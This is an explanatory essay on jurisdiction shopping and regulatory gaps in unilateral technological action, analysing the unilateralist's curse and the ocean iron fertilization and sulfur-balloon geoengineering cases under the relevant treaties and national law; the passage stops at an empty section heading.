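# Jurisdiction shopping and regulatory gaps in unilateral technological action

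## How can choosing a place put an action beyond a regulator's reach?

Jurisdiction shopping, also called regulatory arbitrage or forum shopping, is the practice of choosing where to act, incorporate or register because the rules there are weaker. Political scientists have found it in tax, financial and environmental regulation. In *Innovation and Interdependence*, O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2024) argue that new technologies make it more tempting, because a breakthrough raises the reward for moving fast while countries still differ over what to allow.

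The practice matters most when the act affects people who had no say in it. A company that moves its headquarters to save tax mainly costs its old government money, but one that alters an ocean or a crowded orbit affects everyone, including people whose governments would have refused permission. A unilateral actor is a person, company or state that takes such an action without the agreement of those it affects. The clearest cases are fertilizing the Pacific with iron, sending sulfur into the stratosphere by balloon, modifying human embryos and launching unlicensed satellites. Developers of the most capable AI models may have some of the same options.

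Whether a change of place helps such an actor depends on which states have legal authority over the act and which of those states can use that authority. People easily confuse these two questions.

### The grounds for claiming authority

Every state claims authority over what happens on its territory, and other grounds for jurisdiction add to that authority. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a 1987 digest, a state may make law for conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part on its territory, for its nationals at home and abroad, for foreign conduct with a substantial effect on its territory, and for certain foreign conduct directed against its security.

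A state can claim territorial jurisdiction even when only part of the conduct took place on its territory. *Jurisdiction Unbound* (Krisch, 2022) describes the US prosecution of officials of FIFA, the world football association, for taking bribes. Most of the defendants were citizens of Caribbean and Latin American countries, and they had made their arrangements in Switzerland and elsewhere. But some of the money had passed through US banks, and some participants had travelled through New York airports with bribery cheques. The prosecutors treated these links as enough for jurisdiction, and neither Switzerland nor the other countries seem to have protested. An actor who moves abroad but keeps paying people through a bank at home may therefore still be within the home regulator's reach.

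States can regulate their nationals abroad, and the International Law Commission (2006), a United Nations body that works on codifying international law, counts companies, aircraft and ships among those nationals. But states leave much of this power unused. Common-law countries tend to prosecute their citizens only for very serious crimes committed abroad. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, explains that US courts go further and presume a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. An American who does abroad what a federal statute forbids at home may therefore have broken no US law, simply because Congress never considered the case.

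A version of the nationality rule applies to ships. On the high seas, the waters beyond every state's exclusive economic zone (which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast), a ship is subject to the law of its flag state, the state that registered it. Krisch cites a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice that foreign vessels are outside EU jurisdiction on the high seas but can be punished for illegal fishing there once they call at an EU port. An owner who chooses a registry therefore also chooses the law that applies to the voyage, at least until the ship calls at a port.

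Effects jurisdiction lets a state regulate conduct that took place entirely abroad if it has a substantial effect at home. It is the least settled of these grounds, although it seems the natural one to use against unilateral action. Krisch finds it still contested, especially outside competition law, where it began. Acts whose effects spread over the whole planet pose a further difficulty, because a slight change to the atmosphere, for example, would arguably give each of nearly two hundred states only a weak claim.

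The newest US restatement tries to base all these grounds on a single principle, that a state may regulate a subject to which it has a "genuine connection". Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not define the phrase more closely. He asks whether merely using a US correspondent account to clear a dollar payment should count, which the restatement does not settle.

### Making a rule and enforcing it

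Lawyers divide jurisdiction into the power to prescribe (to make law for people, property or conduct), the power to adjudicate (to apply that law, mainly through courts) and the power to enforce (to compel compliance). The grounds above concern the power to prescribe, which a state can hold over an act abroad even when it has no means of stopping it.

The standard authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927. Turkey had prosecuted a French officer for the deaths of Turkish nationals in a collision on the high seas, and France objected. According to the International Law Commission, the Permanent Court of International Justice said that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a rule of international law permits it. Within its own territory, however, a state has broad discretion to apply its law to events elsewhere. Turkey could use that discretion because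 the French ship had sailed on to Istanbul.

States have sometimes ignored the limit on enforcement. After Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann in Argentina and took him to Israel for trial, the Security Council asked Israel to make appropriate reparation. A regulator will not send agents abroad over a permit dispute, but it can ask the other state for help or wait for the person, ship or money to enter its territory.

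Krisch thinks regulators can do rather well by waiting until a foreign company needs access to their markets. In his account, the formal limits on jurisdiction over global business have become so loose that states "face few limits other than those of factual control". A bank that needs dollars or a manufacturer that wants European customers has to obey, wherever it keeps its head office. This seriously challenges the idea that an actor can escape by moving. But his examples come from business regulation, and he warns that they may not be representative. They involve firms that return to the same ports and markets repeatedly. A distant regulator has much less leverage over a person who needs to act only once and has no customers to lose. Punishment can also come too late to undo the harm, since a fine imposed two years after someone releases something into the sea does not remove it.

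### Shopping, gaps and violations

Critics of a controversial project often say that its backers "exploited a loophole", a phrase that covers legally different situations requiring different evidence.

Suppose a company wants to release engineered bacteria into a river to digest plastic waste, but expects its home country to refuse the required permit. If it moves the project to a neighbouring country because the law there is laxer, it is shopping for a jurisdiction. If it had always been based in the neighbouring country, and that country had no law on engineered bacteria, it would be acting in a regulatory gap it did not seek out. If it stays at home and secretly releases the bacteria without a permit, it is breaking the law.

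To show that an actor shopped for a jurisdiction, one has to prove that it knew about the stricter rule and chose the place because of the difference. Being in a lax country is not enough, since the actor may have gone there for cheap labour, warm water or access to a boat. A regulatory gap depends only on the law, so it exists whatever the actor's motive. If the home country's permit rule covers its nationals abroad, the company that moved has both shopped for a jurisdiction and broken the law.

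Gaps themselves come in several kinds. A regulatory gap is any situation in which no binding, enforced rule covers an action, and a rule can fail to be binding or enforced in more than one way. The differences are easiest to see with the bacteria held constant and only the law changing:

1. **No rule.** The country regulates sewage, pesticides and animal diseases. Nobody in its parliament ever considered engineered microbes, so the release is lawful.
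2. **A non-binding rule.** Forty governments have adopted a resolution asking states not to allow releases until scientists have reviewed the risks. The resolution creates no enforceable duty, and the country has passed no law of its own to carry it out.
3. **A binding rule without a penalty.** A statute requires a permit, but it contains no fine, no prison term and no power to halt the work. The company breaks the law and loses nothing.
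4. **A rule that nobody checks before the act.** The statute has a permit requirement and a heavy fine. No inspector visits the site, however, and no supplier has to see the permit before selling the equipment. The ministry learns about the release from a newspaper.
5. **A rule that binds only in another state.** The home country has the permit, the fine and the inspectors, but its statute covers only its own territory. The company releases the bacteria across the border.

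Real cases are harder to classify. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt note that new technologies often fall under a mixture of old rules written for other purposes, so there may be reasonable disagreement about whether the pesticide law covers bacteria. When the gap is a missing penalty or a missing inspection, the company has still broken the law, so an action can be illegal even though nothing prevents it. Only the last kind of gap requires a second country, but a jurisdiction shopper can look abroad for any of the other four.

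The missing check is probably the most worrying gap for an irreversible act, because the written rules look strict. The fine may deter a company that has assets and expects to stay in business, but it does little to deter one that is certain it is right and is prepared to pay.

### Why one permissive place may be enough

A world with many regulators has a problem that no single regulator can see alone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes its general form. When any one of many actors can carry out a project alone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens.

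Their model starts from *N* actors who all want what is best for everyone. The project's true value is *V\**, which here is negative, so nobody should go ahead. No actor knows this. Each sees an estimate, *V\** plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let *F* be the cumulative distribution function of the error, that is, the chance that the error falls at or below a given value. Then a single actor wrongly goes ahead with probability

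*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V\**)

and, if the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the *N* actors does so is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is about 16%. *P* is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is greedy or reckless and the errors are unbiased. Even if the average estimate is very good, the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize was worth.

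A careful bidder corrects for this by bidding less, and a careful actor can similarly consider what it would imply to be the only one in favour. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, values and errors both follow a normal distribution with variance 1. With two actors, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54; with four, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore objects to treating the curse as something that affects all agents. The objection is partly fair, but it seems unlikely that a legislature would raise its own threshold because forty others might be considering the same question.

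Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors follow existing institutions where doing so would lift the unilateralist's curse. But if no international law covers the subject, deferring to national law recreates the problem among states, since "the nation that evaluates the initiative most positively is most likely to allow it". States are then the actors in the model, and a state goes ahead by permitting the initiative.

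Suppose 39 countries each have a 5% chance of permitting some act, and each decides independently. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.95^39, or about 14%. The chance that at least one permits it is

1 − 0.95^39 ≈ 86%.

Each of these countries almost certainly forbids the act, yet an actor free to choose among them would probably find one that permits it. If 20 of the 39 sign a fully effective ban and the other 19 carry on as before, the chance that at least one country permits the act only falls to 62%. To bring it down to 5% without a ban, every country would have to cut its own chance of permitting the act to roughly 0.13%.

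The 5% figure is invented, and the calculation gives the chance that such a place exists, not that anyone uses it. States also differ for reasons other than random error. O’Brien-Udry and Pratt trace the differences between national gene-editing rules to culture, religion, history and state capacity, and a government with too few staff to write a rule has not estimated anything. The arithmetic still holds because it requires only probabilities and independence, though the result may not deserve the name "curse".

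*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends unilateral action by citing a concession from Bostrom and colleagues that much recognised progress began with mavericks whom most contemporaries would have stopped. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with his clearance presumably thought it wrong. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that a push towards unilateral action did them good. Neither side counts cases. By the essay's reasoning, a country that permits what others forbid could be the one that got the answer right. This is a decent argument for letting countries' rules differ, but only where mistakes can be undone.

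Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but doubts that it matters often. He finds it very unlikely that a single city would start a project with global consequences over the objections of the rest of the world, because states have learned to negotiate over such projects and share information when they do. He makes exceptions for small risks of extreme harm, under-regulated areas and new technologies. Much contested technology falls under these exceptions, so his argument is least reassuring in the cases at issue here.

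The assumption most likely to fail is that countries decide independently. Governments copy one another's statutes and hire the same experts. If all 39 countries follow one leader, there is only one decision, and the chance of finding a permissive country drops from 86% to 5%. If they fall into five blocs that each decide once, the chance is about 23%. The average number of permissive countries stays just under two in every case, but with perfect copying there is a 95% chance that no country permits the act and a 5% chance that all of them do. Competition between governments could instead raise the chance of finding a permissive country. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt expect some governments to loosen their rules to attract researchers and investment, although they note that competition sometimes produces a "race to the top" instead. If competition raised each country's chance of permitting the act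 from 5% to 10%, the chance of finding at least one permissive country would rise from 86% to 98%.

None of this helps an actor who cannot move. Someone tied to one country has only that country's 5% chance, while someone who could work in three has about a 14% chance. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt list freedom of movement as one of three conditions for regulatory arbitrage, along with higher returns from the technology and differences between national rules. Heavy equipment can prevent movement, and so can governments: after the Second World War, the United States placed visa restrictions and travel controls on scientists with nuclear weapons expertise. Where such barriers hold, a country can be strict without driving the work abroad. But if the equipment fits in a suitcase or a foreign contractor will do the job, the actor can choose among nearly all 39 countries. The home state can then rely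 only on the laws it applies to its own nationals, and only if they want to return.

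## How did iron reach the Pacific despite treaties on ocean dumping?

In early 2007 Planktos, a small California company, announced that it would fertilize the Pacific near the Galápagos Islands with about 100 tons of iron dust. Large areas of the open ocean have very little iron but most of the other nutrients that microscopic algae called phytoplankton need. Adding iron there can set off a bloom, which absorbs carbon dioxide as it grows, and some of the carbon sinks when the algae die. Planktos's founder, Russ George, hoped to sell carbon credits for the carbon removed.

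Scientists doubted that much of the carbon would stay down and worried that decaying blooms could strip oxygen from deeper water or give off other greenhouse gases. But almost anyone could try iron fertilization. In the law review article *A Green Herring*, Branson (2014) notes that garden suppliers sell iron sulphate in bulk and that the hardest thing to get is a ship fit for the high seas. A state that wants to control iron fertilization must therefore rely mostly on its power over ships and ports.

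### The voyage that the US act did not cover

The American statute is the Marine Protection, Research, and Sanctuaries Act of 1972, better known as the Ocean Dumping Act. As Branson describes it, a person needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in three situations:

- carrying material out of the United States in order to dump it, wherever the dumping takes place;
- carrying material for dumping on a US vessel, from any port in the world;
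- dumping within the US territorial sea or contiguous zone, which together reach 24 nautical miles from the coast.

The Galápagos are a long way from US waters, so only the flag and the port of departure mattered to Planktos.

| Ship | Where it sets out with the iron | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| US-flagged | US port | Yes, because of both flag and port |
| US-flagged | Foreign port | Yes, because of the flag |
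| Foreign-flagged | US port | Yes, because of the port |
| Foreign-flagged | Foreign port | No |

Whether the act requires a permit depends on the ship, the port and whether the iron is released in US coastal waters, not on the nationality of the people involved. A Californian company could send an all-American crew on a foreign ship from a foreign port and need no permit if it stayed outside those waters. Congress could have covered that voyage, because states may regulate their nationals abroad.

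Planktos seems to have understood this well. ETC Group (2007), which campaigned against the project, reported in June of that year that the EPA had warned the company about using a US-flagged ship, and that the company told US officials it would find another flag or another ship. Branson goes further, reporting that Planktos told the EPA it would not fly a US flag, leave from a US harbour or release iron in the contiguous zone. That reply matches the statute point by point, so somebody at Planktos had very likely read it.

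Both accounts are secondhand reports of the company's letter. ETC Group was an opponent, and Branson took his version from an earlier law article. But they agree about the flag, and ETC Group wrote during the dispute, so the evidence that Planktos intended to change flags is good. The evidence about the port is somewhat weaker. Either way, the company knew of the stricter rule and arranged the voyage to avoid it, which is jurisdiction shopping.

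Planktos's choice to go far out to sea is much weaker evidence of jurisdiction shopping than its choice of a foreign flag, which had no obvious scientific purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Geoengineering*, most studies of iron fertilization have taken place in international waters because iron tends to be scarcer there than near the coast.

The release never happened, though the law had little to do with that. Environmental groups petitioned the EPA to intervene, and Greenpeace stationed a vessel near the site to intercept the ship. The encyclopedia article *Iron fertilization* reports that Planktos cancelled the project in 2008 for lack of funding and blamed environmental organisations. The company went bankrupt that year, according to Scientific American's *Can Controversial Ocean Iron Fertilization Save Salmon?* The campaign may well have frightened off investors,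 but that is the company's explanation, and carbon credits for a disputed method would have been hard to sell anyway.

### How a ban on dumping applies to fertilizer

Two treaties deal with dumping at sea. The London Convention of 1972 bans the dumping of listed substances. The London Protocol of 1996, which its parties intend as an eventual replacement, bans the dumping of everything except the materials on a short list.

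Both depend on what counts as dumping. The Convention defines it as the deliberate disposal at sea of wastes or other matter. It exempts matter placed in the sea "for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof", but only if the placement is not contrary to the treaty's aims.

Under the 1972 London Convention, iron fertilization appears to be placement rather than dumping, because the iron is spread for a purpose other than disposal. The legal question is then whether it is contrary to the treaty's aims. The text does little to settle this because its drafters had sewage and toxic waste in mind.

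Planktos forced the parties to take a position. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that administers the treaties, recounts the history in *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*. In 2007 the United States, Greenpeace and the conservation union IUCN all submitted papers on the company's plan. That November the parties agreed that ocean fertilization fell within the scope of both treaties and that large-scale operations were not currently justified. They did not define "large-scale", and they left each state to consider proposals case by case.

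In October 2008, the parties adopted a more precise resolution, LC-LP.1. It defines ocean fertilization as any human activity with "the principal intention of stimulating primary productivity in the oceans", meaning the growth of phytoplankton and other organisms that make organic matter from carbon dioxide. The definition covers fertilization intended to increase salmon stocks as well as fertilization intended to earn carbon credits, but it excludes conventional aquaculture and artificial reefs. The parties agreed that fertilization other than legitimate scientific research "should not be allowed". They also agreed that such fertilization should be considered contrary to the treaties' aims, and so should not qualify for the placement exception.

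A second resolution, in 2010, added a procedure for deciding what is legitimate research. A government first checks whether a proposal has proper scientific attributes, then examines the site, likely effects and risks before deciding whether to authorise it. It should also seek consent from every country that has jurisdiction or is in the region the project might affect. On paper, this is about as good a remedy for unilateral action as one could ask for, but neither resolution is binding.

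In May 2008, the parties to a separate treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, adopted a stricter text. This decision "requests Parties and urges other Governments" to ensure that no ocean fertilization takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis and a global control mechanism. The only exception was for small-scale research in coastal waters that was not used to sell carbon offsets. Branson points out that this exception was almost worthless because nearly every useful iron experiment has to take place in the open ocean.

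A German–Indian expedition, LOHAFEX, tested these decisions in 2009. Its scientists wanted to release six tons of dissolved iron sulphate in the Southern Ocean, and they submitted the plan to the German government. They argued that the site met the coastal-waters condition because it lay downstream of a large land mass and contained coastal species of plankton. The environment ministry concluded that the experiment would not comply, but the research ministry overruled it and the expedition went ahead. Officers of the biodiversity convention noted that carrying out its decisions was entirely up to each party.

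The decision mattered to LOHAFEX because the scientists had asked their government for approval, and it stopped mattering once one ministry disagreed with another. Branson thinks this system is backwards because it burdens researchers who ask permission and does nothing about people who don't. He notes that no peer-reviewed experiment had followed the 2010 framework by the time he wrote. The framework may have discouraged experiments, but scientists also had their own reasons to stop. In 2009, before the framework existed, a group of ocean scientists called in *Nature* for an end to iron fertilization, according to Scientific American.

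### The release off Haida Gwaii

George found his next sponsor in Old Massett, a village of the Indigenous Haida nation on Haida Gwaii, a group of islands off British Columbia. The village council agreed to the project after hearing that it would restore the local salmon, and the village established the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation to carry it out. The council borrowed $2.5 million for the work, more than a fifth of the village's annual budget, and the company hoped to earn the money back by selling carbon offsets. George was the expedition's chief scientist.

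The bank lent the money despite raising concerns in its February 2011 loan approval, about seventeen months before the release, about whether the project was legal and whether anyone would buy the credits, according to documents cited by Scientific American. It was one of the few outsiders with both a reason to examine the plan and the power to stop it, but banks are mainly concerned with whether they will be repaid.

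In July 2012 the fishing vessel *Ocean Pearl* carried the iron to an eddy west of the islands, and the crew released it into the ship's wake over several days. The public learned of it in October.

Scientific American puts the release at roughly 110 metric tons, made up of 91 tons of iron sulphate and nearly 20 tons of iron oxide. Most other accounts give 100 tonnes of iron sulphate, which is probably a rounded figure or one that combines the two materials. By any of these figures, the release was more than ten times the size of LOHAFEX.

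The size of the bloom is less certain. Branson states as fact that it covered more than 10,000 square kilometres. *Canada's ocean fertilization flap, and its significance*, by Edward Parson (Legal Planet, October 2012), gives about the same number but attributes it to the operators. The company's report used the figure for the area the company hoped to restore. Satellite images appear to show a bloom that August, but they can't show how much of it would have grown without the iron.

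The distance from shore matters legally because Canada's exclusive economic zone ends 200 nautical miles (about 370 kilometres) out. Branson places the site on that boundary. Scientific American places it "more than 300 kilometers" west and outside Canadian territorial waters, which end at 12 nautical miles. Because 300 kilometres is only 162 nautical miles, a site could fit that description and still be well inside the zone.

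The best evidence of the site's location is the Canadian delegation's statement to the treaty parties in late 2012, recorded by the IMO, that the incident had occurred "in international waters". The site was therefore probably on the high seas, just outside Canada's exclusive economic zone. Some doubt remains, because people sometimes use "international waters" for everything beyond the territorial sea, and because an embarrassed government may prefer to place the incident outside its own waters.

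Canada very likely had authority on either side of the 200-mile line, because the *Ocean Pearl* set out from the islands of a Canadian province for a Canadian company. Inside the zone, Canada would have had authority as the coastal state. Outside it, the responsibility would have fallen to the ship's flag state or to the state where the crew loaded the iron. Planktos had planned to avoid all three of these links to the United States.

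### Was it a blatant violation?

Critics called the release a flagrant breach of international law. UNESCO's Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission condemned it as a violation of several international conventions. George replied that the moratoria were a "mythology" and did not apply to his project. Parson, who had no stake in the project, mostly agreed with George on the law. He wrote that such interventions exist in "a near legal vacuum" and that the claim of a violation was "simply not true".

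Treaties bind the states that join them, so a private company like the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation could not itself break one. If anyone had violated international law, it was Canada, by failing to control its company and ship.

Parson is clearly right about the biodiversity decision. It was advisory, and he thought it so clumsily drafted that nobody could have said what it required even if it had been binding.

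The London treaties are more difficult. Duncan Currie, an international lawyer, set out the case against the company in a briefing that ETC Group published, Currie (2012), in *A Brief Primer on Ocean Fertilization in the CBD*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The company wanted to replenish nutrients so that plankton would grow, which is ocean fertilization as the 2008 resolution defines it.
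2. Canada's environment minister told Parliament that his department "did not approve this non-scientific event". The project had therefore apparently not gone through the assessment for legitimate research.
3. Under the 2008 resolution, fertilization that is not legitimate research is contrary to the treaties' aims and loses the placement exception.

If so, the release was ordinary dumping, which the treaties oblige their parties to control. This argument is cleverer than claiming that the resolution is law, because the binding rule is the old one against dumping and the resolution only settles how to read it. International lawyers accept that a later agreement among the parties can guide how a treaty is interpreted. Parson's post does not address this argument.

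But the parties still treated the matter as unsettled. When they adopted the 2008 resolution, they also agreed to consider "a potential legally binding resolution or an amendment". By 2009 they were considering eight options, including an interpretative resolution and a change to the definition of dumping. They would have had little need for either if everyone had agreed that the 2008 text closed the exception.

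The parties to the London Convention and London Protocol responded to the release with similar caution. In *International concern over ocean fertilization received unanimous backing* (2012), they expressed "grave concern", repeated that such activities "should not be allowed" and recognised that Canada was investigating. They did not declare that Canada or anyone else had broken either treaty.

"Blatant" is therefore too strong. There was a respectable argument that the release counted as dumping, but it depended on a resolution whose legal force the parties had left unclear for four years. Parson's word "vacuum" fairly describes what international law could do to the company. He didn't apply it to the company's whole legal position, which it would describe poorly, and he thought the more interesting question was whether the project had broken Canadian law.

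### What Indigenous ownership changed

Scientific American reported that the *Ocean Pearl* sailed under the flag of the Old Massett Village Council, and that the international agreements applied only to national governments. A reader might conclude that Haida ownership exempted the voyage from them.

The Haida village's ownership of the company almost certainly did not change which laws applied. Only states can give a ship its nationality, so a village flag would not have replaced Canadian law with Haida law on the high seas. A ship with no state's registration would have been worse off, since any country's warship may stop and board a stateless vessel there. Branson says the Canadian dumping rules depend on the vessel and the port of departure, neither of which changes with who owns the company. The treaties did not bind the company, and they would not have bound it if a Vancouver bank had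 owned it either.

Village ownership did make the project look more sympathetic than a California entrepreneur selling carbon credits would have. George described it as "a tiny village of people trying to take care of their backyard". Ken Rea, the village's chief councillor, gave the motive more plainly, telling reporters that "the salmon are gone". After officials searched the company's office in 2013, George's website described the search as a raid on a "village science office".

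The village did not represent all the Haida, however. The Council of the Haida Nation governs the whole nation, and its president at the time, Guujaaw, gave reason to doubt even the village's consent. He told the *Guardian* in October 2012 that the villagers had voted for what they understood to be a salmon enhancement project, and that they would not have agreed if they had known about possible harm or a breach of an international convention.

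Gannon and Hulme, who studied the dispute locally, found three viewpoints among the islands' residents, reflecting different ideas about planetary limits, how people can know natural systems and what they owe to nature. Residents also argued over the company's attempts to link its brand to the Haida name and the nation's reputation for looking after its environment. Branson worries that geoengineering companies that fail in the carbon markets may turn to politically weaker nations for money.

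Even a fully informed vote in Old Massett would have given only the village's consent. Under the 2010 framework, the Canadian government should have sought consent from every country in the region that the iron might affect.

### Canadian law and the investigation

Canada ratified the London Convention in 1975 and implements it through Part 7 of the Canadian Environmental Protection Act. According to Branson, its provisions resemble those of the US act, so officials would have to prove that the iron departed on a Canadian vessel or from a Canadian port. That seems fairly easy to prove for an expedition from Haida Gwaii.

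Proving that this was dumping would have been harder. Parliament wrote the provisions to carry out the treaty, so a defence lawyer would probably have argued that the company had placed the iron for a purpose other than disposal. The prosecution would then have needed an argument like Currie's, and would have had to persuade a criminal court to rely on a resolution that uses the word "should".

It is also unclear what the government knew beforehand. The company's chief executive said it had notified officials repeatedly, while the minister said his department had not approved the project. Both statements can be true. If they are, officials had some warning and the ship still sailed, so the main failure would be that they did not check the project before it went ahead. Planktos had relied on a different gap, a statute that did not cover its voyage.

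Enforcement officers opened their investigation before the story became public, and searched the company's office and seized evidence on 27 March 2013. Branson's June 2014 article reports no arrests and no legal action against George. By then, the investigation had produced no ruling to guide other companies on whether fertilizing the sea without a permit is dumping under Canadian law.

### The amendment that is still not in force

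In October 2013, fifteen months after the release, the parties to the Protocol adopted an amendment that would remove most of the uncertainty. It creates a category of marine geoengineering with its own rules, which would not depend on the meaning of "mere disposal". A party would have to prohibit listed activities unless it had issued a permit. Ocean fertilization is so far the only listed activity, and a party could permit it only as legitimate scientific research. The definition covers interventions that "manipulate natural processes, including to counteract anthropogenic climate change", so a salmon project could be covered even if it claimed no climate purpose.

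The amendment was still not in force in October 2026. Two-thirds of the Protocol's parties, or 37 of 55, must accept it. Dixon (2025), in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*, counted nine that had: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* lists the same nine, with acceptances dated from June 2016 to May 2025. Canada is not among them. At the rate of nine acceptances in thirteen years, the other 28 would take about forty more years.

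Three of the nine came within a single year, so the pace may be picking up. In 2025 the parties also drew up a work plan to increase ratifications, as they announced in IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*. But they disagree on how far to let companies remove carbon dioxide at sea, according to Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), which also quotes a US government strategy of November 2024 in which private funding has "a key role" in the field. Dixon reports that many parties were worried about the number of private projects under way or planned, some without permits.

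Even an amendment in force would leave room for jurisdiction shopping. Under Article 21.3 of the Protocol, summarised in the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*, an amendment takes effect only for the parties that have accepted it. If 37 parties accepted, the new duty would not bind the other 18 or any state outside the Protocol. To avoid the duty, a successor to Planktos would need to register its ship and find a port among these states, though stricter states might still inspect the ship when it called at their ports.

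The High Seas Treaty has moved much faster. It took effect in January 2026, and companies planning activities that could harm marine life on the high seas must now carry out environmental impact assessments to its standards, according to The Independent's *What is the High Seas Treaty?*. The United States has signed but not ratified it. By September it had 100 ratifications, with Canada's among the latest, according to Hutchins (2026) in *100 countries in*. Requiring an assessment does not prohibit an activity, but a Canadian company planning to repeat the 2012 voyage would find it much harder to argue that no binding international rule applied.

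The relationship between the new treaty and the old ones is still unsettled. The London parties agreed to study it at their meeting of 5 to 9 October 2026, according to PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026). They also adopted assessment frameworks for research into ocean fertilization and two other methods. These should help a government that has received a proposal, but in 2012 the Canadian government had never approved one.

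## Which rules applied to sulfur balloons in Mexico and the United States?

States can control a company that wants to put iron in the ocean through its ship's flag and port, but a sulfur balloon needs neither. Late in 2023, according to Michigan Public (2024), an RV carrying balloons and metal tanks of helium and sulfur dioxide pulled into a parking lot on the edge of Silicon Valley. Luke Iseman, who had founded Make Sunsets with Andrew Song in 2022, was in charge. When Iseman (2022) announced the business to an online geoengineering group in *Actively Launching*, another member replied with a copy of the company's FAQ, which put the cost of starting up at under $50,000.

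Sulfur dioxide that reaches the stratosphere turns into tiny droplets of sulfuric acid, which reflect some sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally, and the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo temporarily cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C (Carabajal, Santi and colleagues, *No Governance Is Governance*, 2025). Researchers call the deliberate version stratospheric aerosol injection, and it is the best-known form of solar geoengineering.

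Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits", each representing one gram of sulfur dioxide. The company claims that one gram offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. Carabajal and colleagues call this formula misleading because the sulfur is gone after about a year while the carbon dioxide stays for centuries, and because the formula comes from research on planet-wide deployment over decades.

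The balloons have released very little sulfur. SRM360's *Make Sunsets*, an entry in a catalogue of outdoor experiments, lists just over 140 kilograms from more than 160 balloons since February 2023. About 23 flights from San Francisco to New York emit as much, by Iseman's own figure for that route. Russell Seitz, a critic of the company, estimated that one degree of cooling would take at least a million tonnes a year, roughly seven million times the company's total. These balloons have not changed the climate, but Make Sunsets wants to grow, and a much larger operator would face the same rules the company has faced so far.

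### Two balloons in Baja California

*Make Sunsets* (Iseman, 2022), a series of posts to the same online group, gives the fullest account of the first launches. In April 2022 Iseman burned sulfur, captured the gas, put it into balloons with helium and released two of them. The balloons carried no tracking equipment, so although he guessed that they had burst at 25 to 30 kilometres, he could not confirm that they had reached the stratosphere. Daniele Visioni, a climate scientist, pointed out in reply that above about 29 kilometres the air is too warm for the droplets formed from the gas to survive, so even a successful flight might have produced nothing.

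Sources differ on other details. The company's published answers put the payload at less than 10 grams per balloon, and Iseman later wrote "several grams". Biermann (2023), in *Mexico Bans Solar Geoengineering Experiments*, gives 10 to 500 grams, which matches the company's plans for its next flights and probably doesn't describe the first two. Iseman gave the site only as Baja California, which can mean the Mexican state or, loosely, the whole peninsula, including a second state. SRM360's *US Environmental Protection Agency Shines Spotlight on “Make Sunsets”* (2025) places the activity in the state. Carabajal and colleagues date the launch to April 2023, which can't be right because Iseman was already answering questions about it in December 2022.

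Accounts also differ on who carried out the launch. Miller writes in *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* that Iseman acted through his startup. Iseman described the April flights as a self-funded "science project" that predated Make Sunsets as a business, and his version seems more likely. Notes to a Challenging Climate podcast interview date his blog post "Geoengineering Now" to 4 April 2022 and place it just before he began the effort, and he did not tell the geoengineering group that credits were on sale until December. The difference hardly mattered for Mexico, because territorial jurisdiction covers individual visitors as well as companies.

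### Why Mexico?

In the online group, Josh Horton asked Iseman why he had not launched in the United States. Oliver Morton, a writer at *The Economist*, said that without an explanation it was hard not to see the choice as people from a rich country picking a poorer one "for nefarious reasons".

Iseman replied in January 2023 that he spent more than four months a year in Baja and had bought land there over a year before he thought of starting the company. He also wanted to launch in or near the tropics, where the particles stay up longer and so cool more per gram. *How two weather balloons led Mexico to ban solar geoengineering* (Garrison, 2023) reports that he gave Reuters much the same answer, adding that he had a truck and camper there and thought the region beautiful. He did not mention Mexican law in either answer. Biermann, a political scientist who campaigns for an international agreement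 against solar geoengineering, speculates that the company was "possibly fearing legal or public repercussions" at home.

Convenience is a plausible reason for launching in Baja California, given that the operation involved two untracked balloons and a camper. Tropical latitude is a weaker reason, since the whole state lies north of the Tropic of Cancer, and how long the particles stayed up can't have mattered much for a few grams that Iseman said were mainly meant to show him he could do it. Latitude better explains his later plans. The company asked for introductions to countries willing to host launch sites, and Iseman was particularly interested in equatorial islands threatened by climate change.

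He was less forthcoming about permission. When Horton asked about consultations and permits, Iseman answered that he had nothing to add. The company wrote in its published answers that academics had tried this kind of work before but "were canceled due to well-intentioned but misguided activism". Iseman evidently knew that a project can be stopped if it asks for permission first. That gave him a motive for not asking, but it doesn't explain why he chose Mexico. He could have launched without asking in Nevada just as easily, and within a year he more or less did.

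### An announcement without a law

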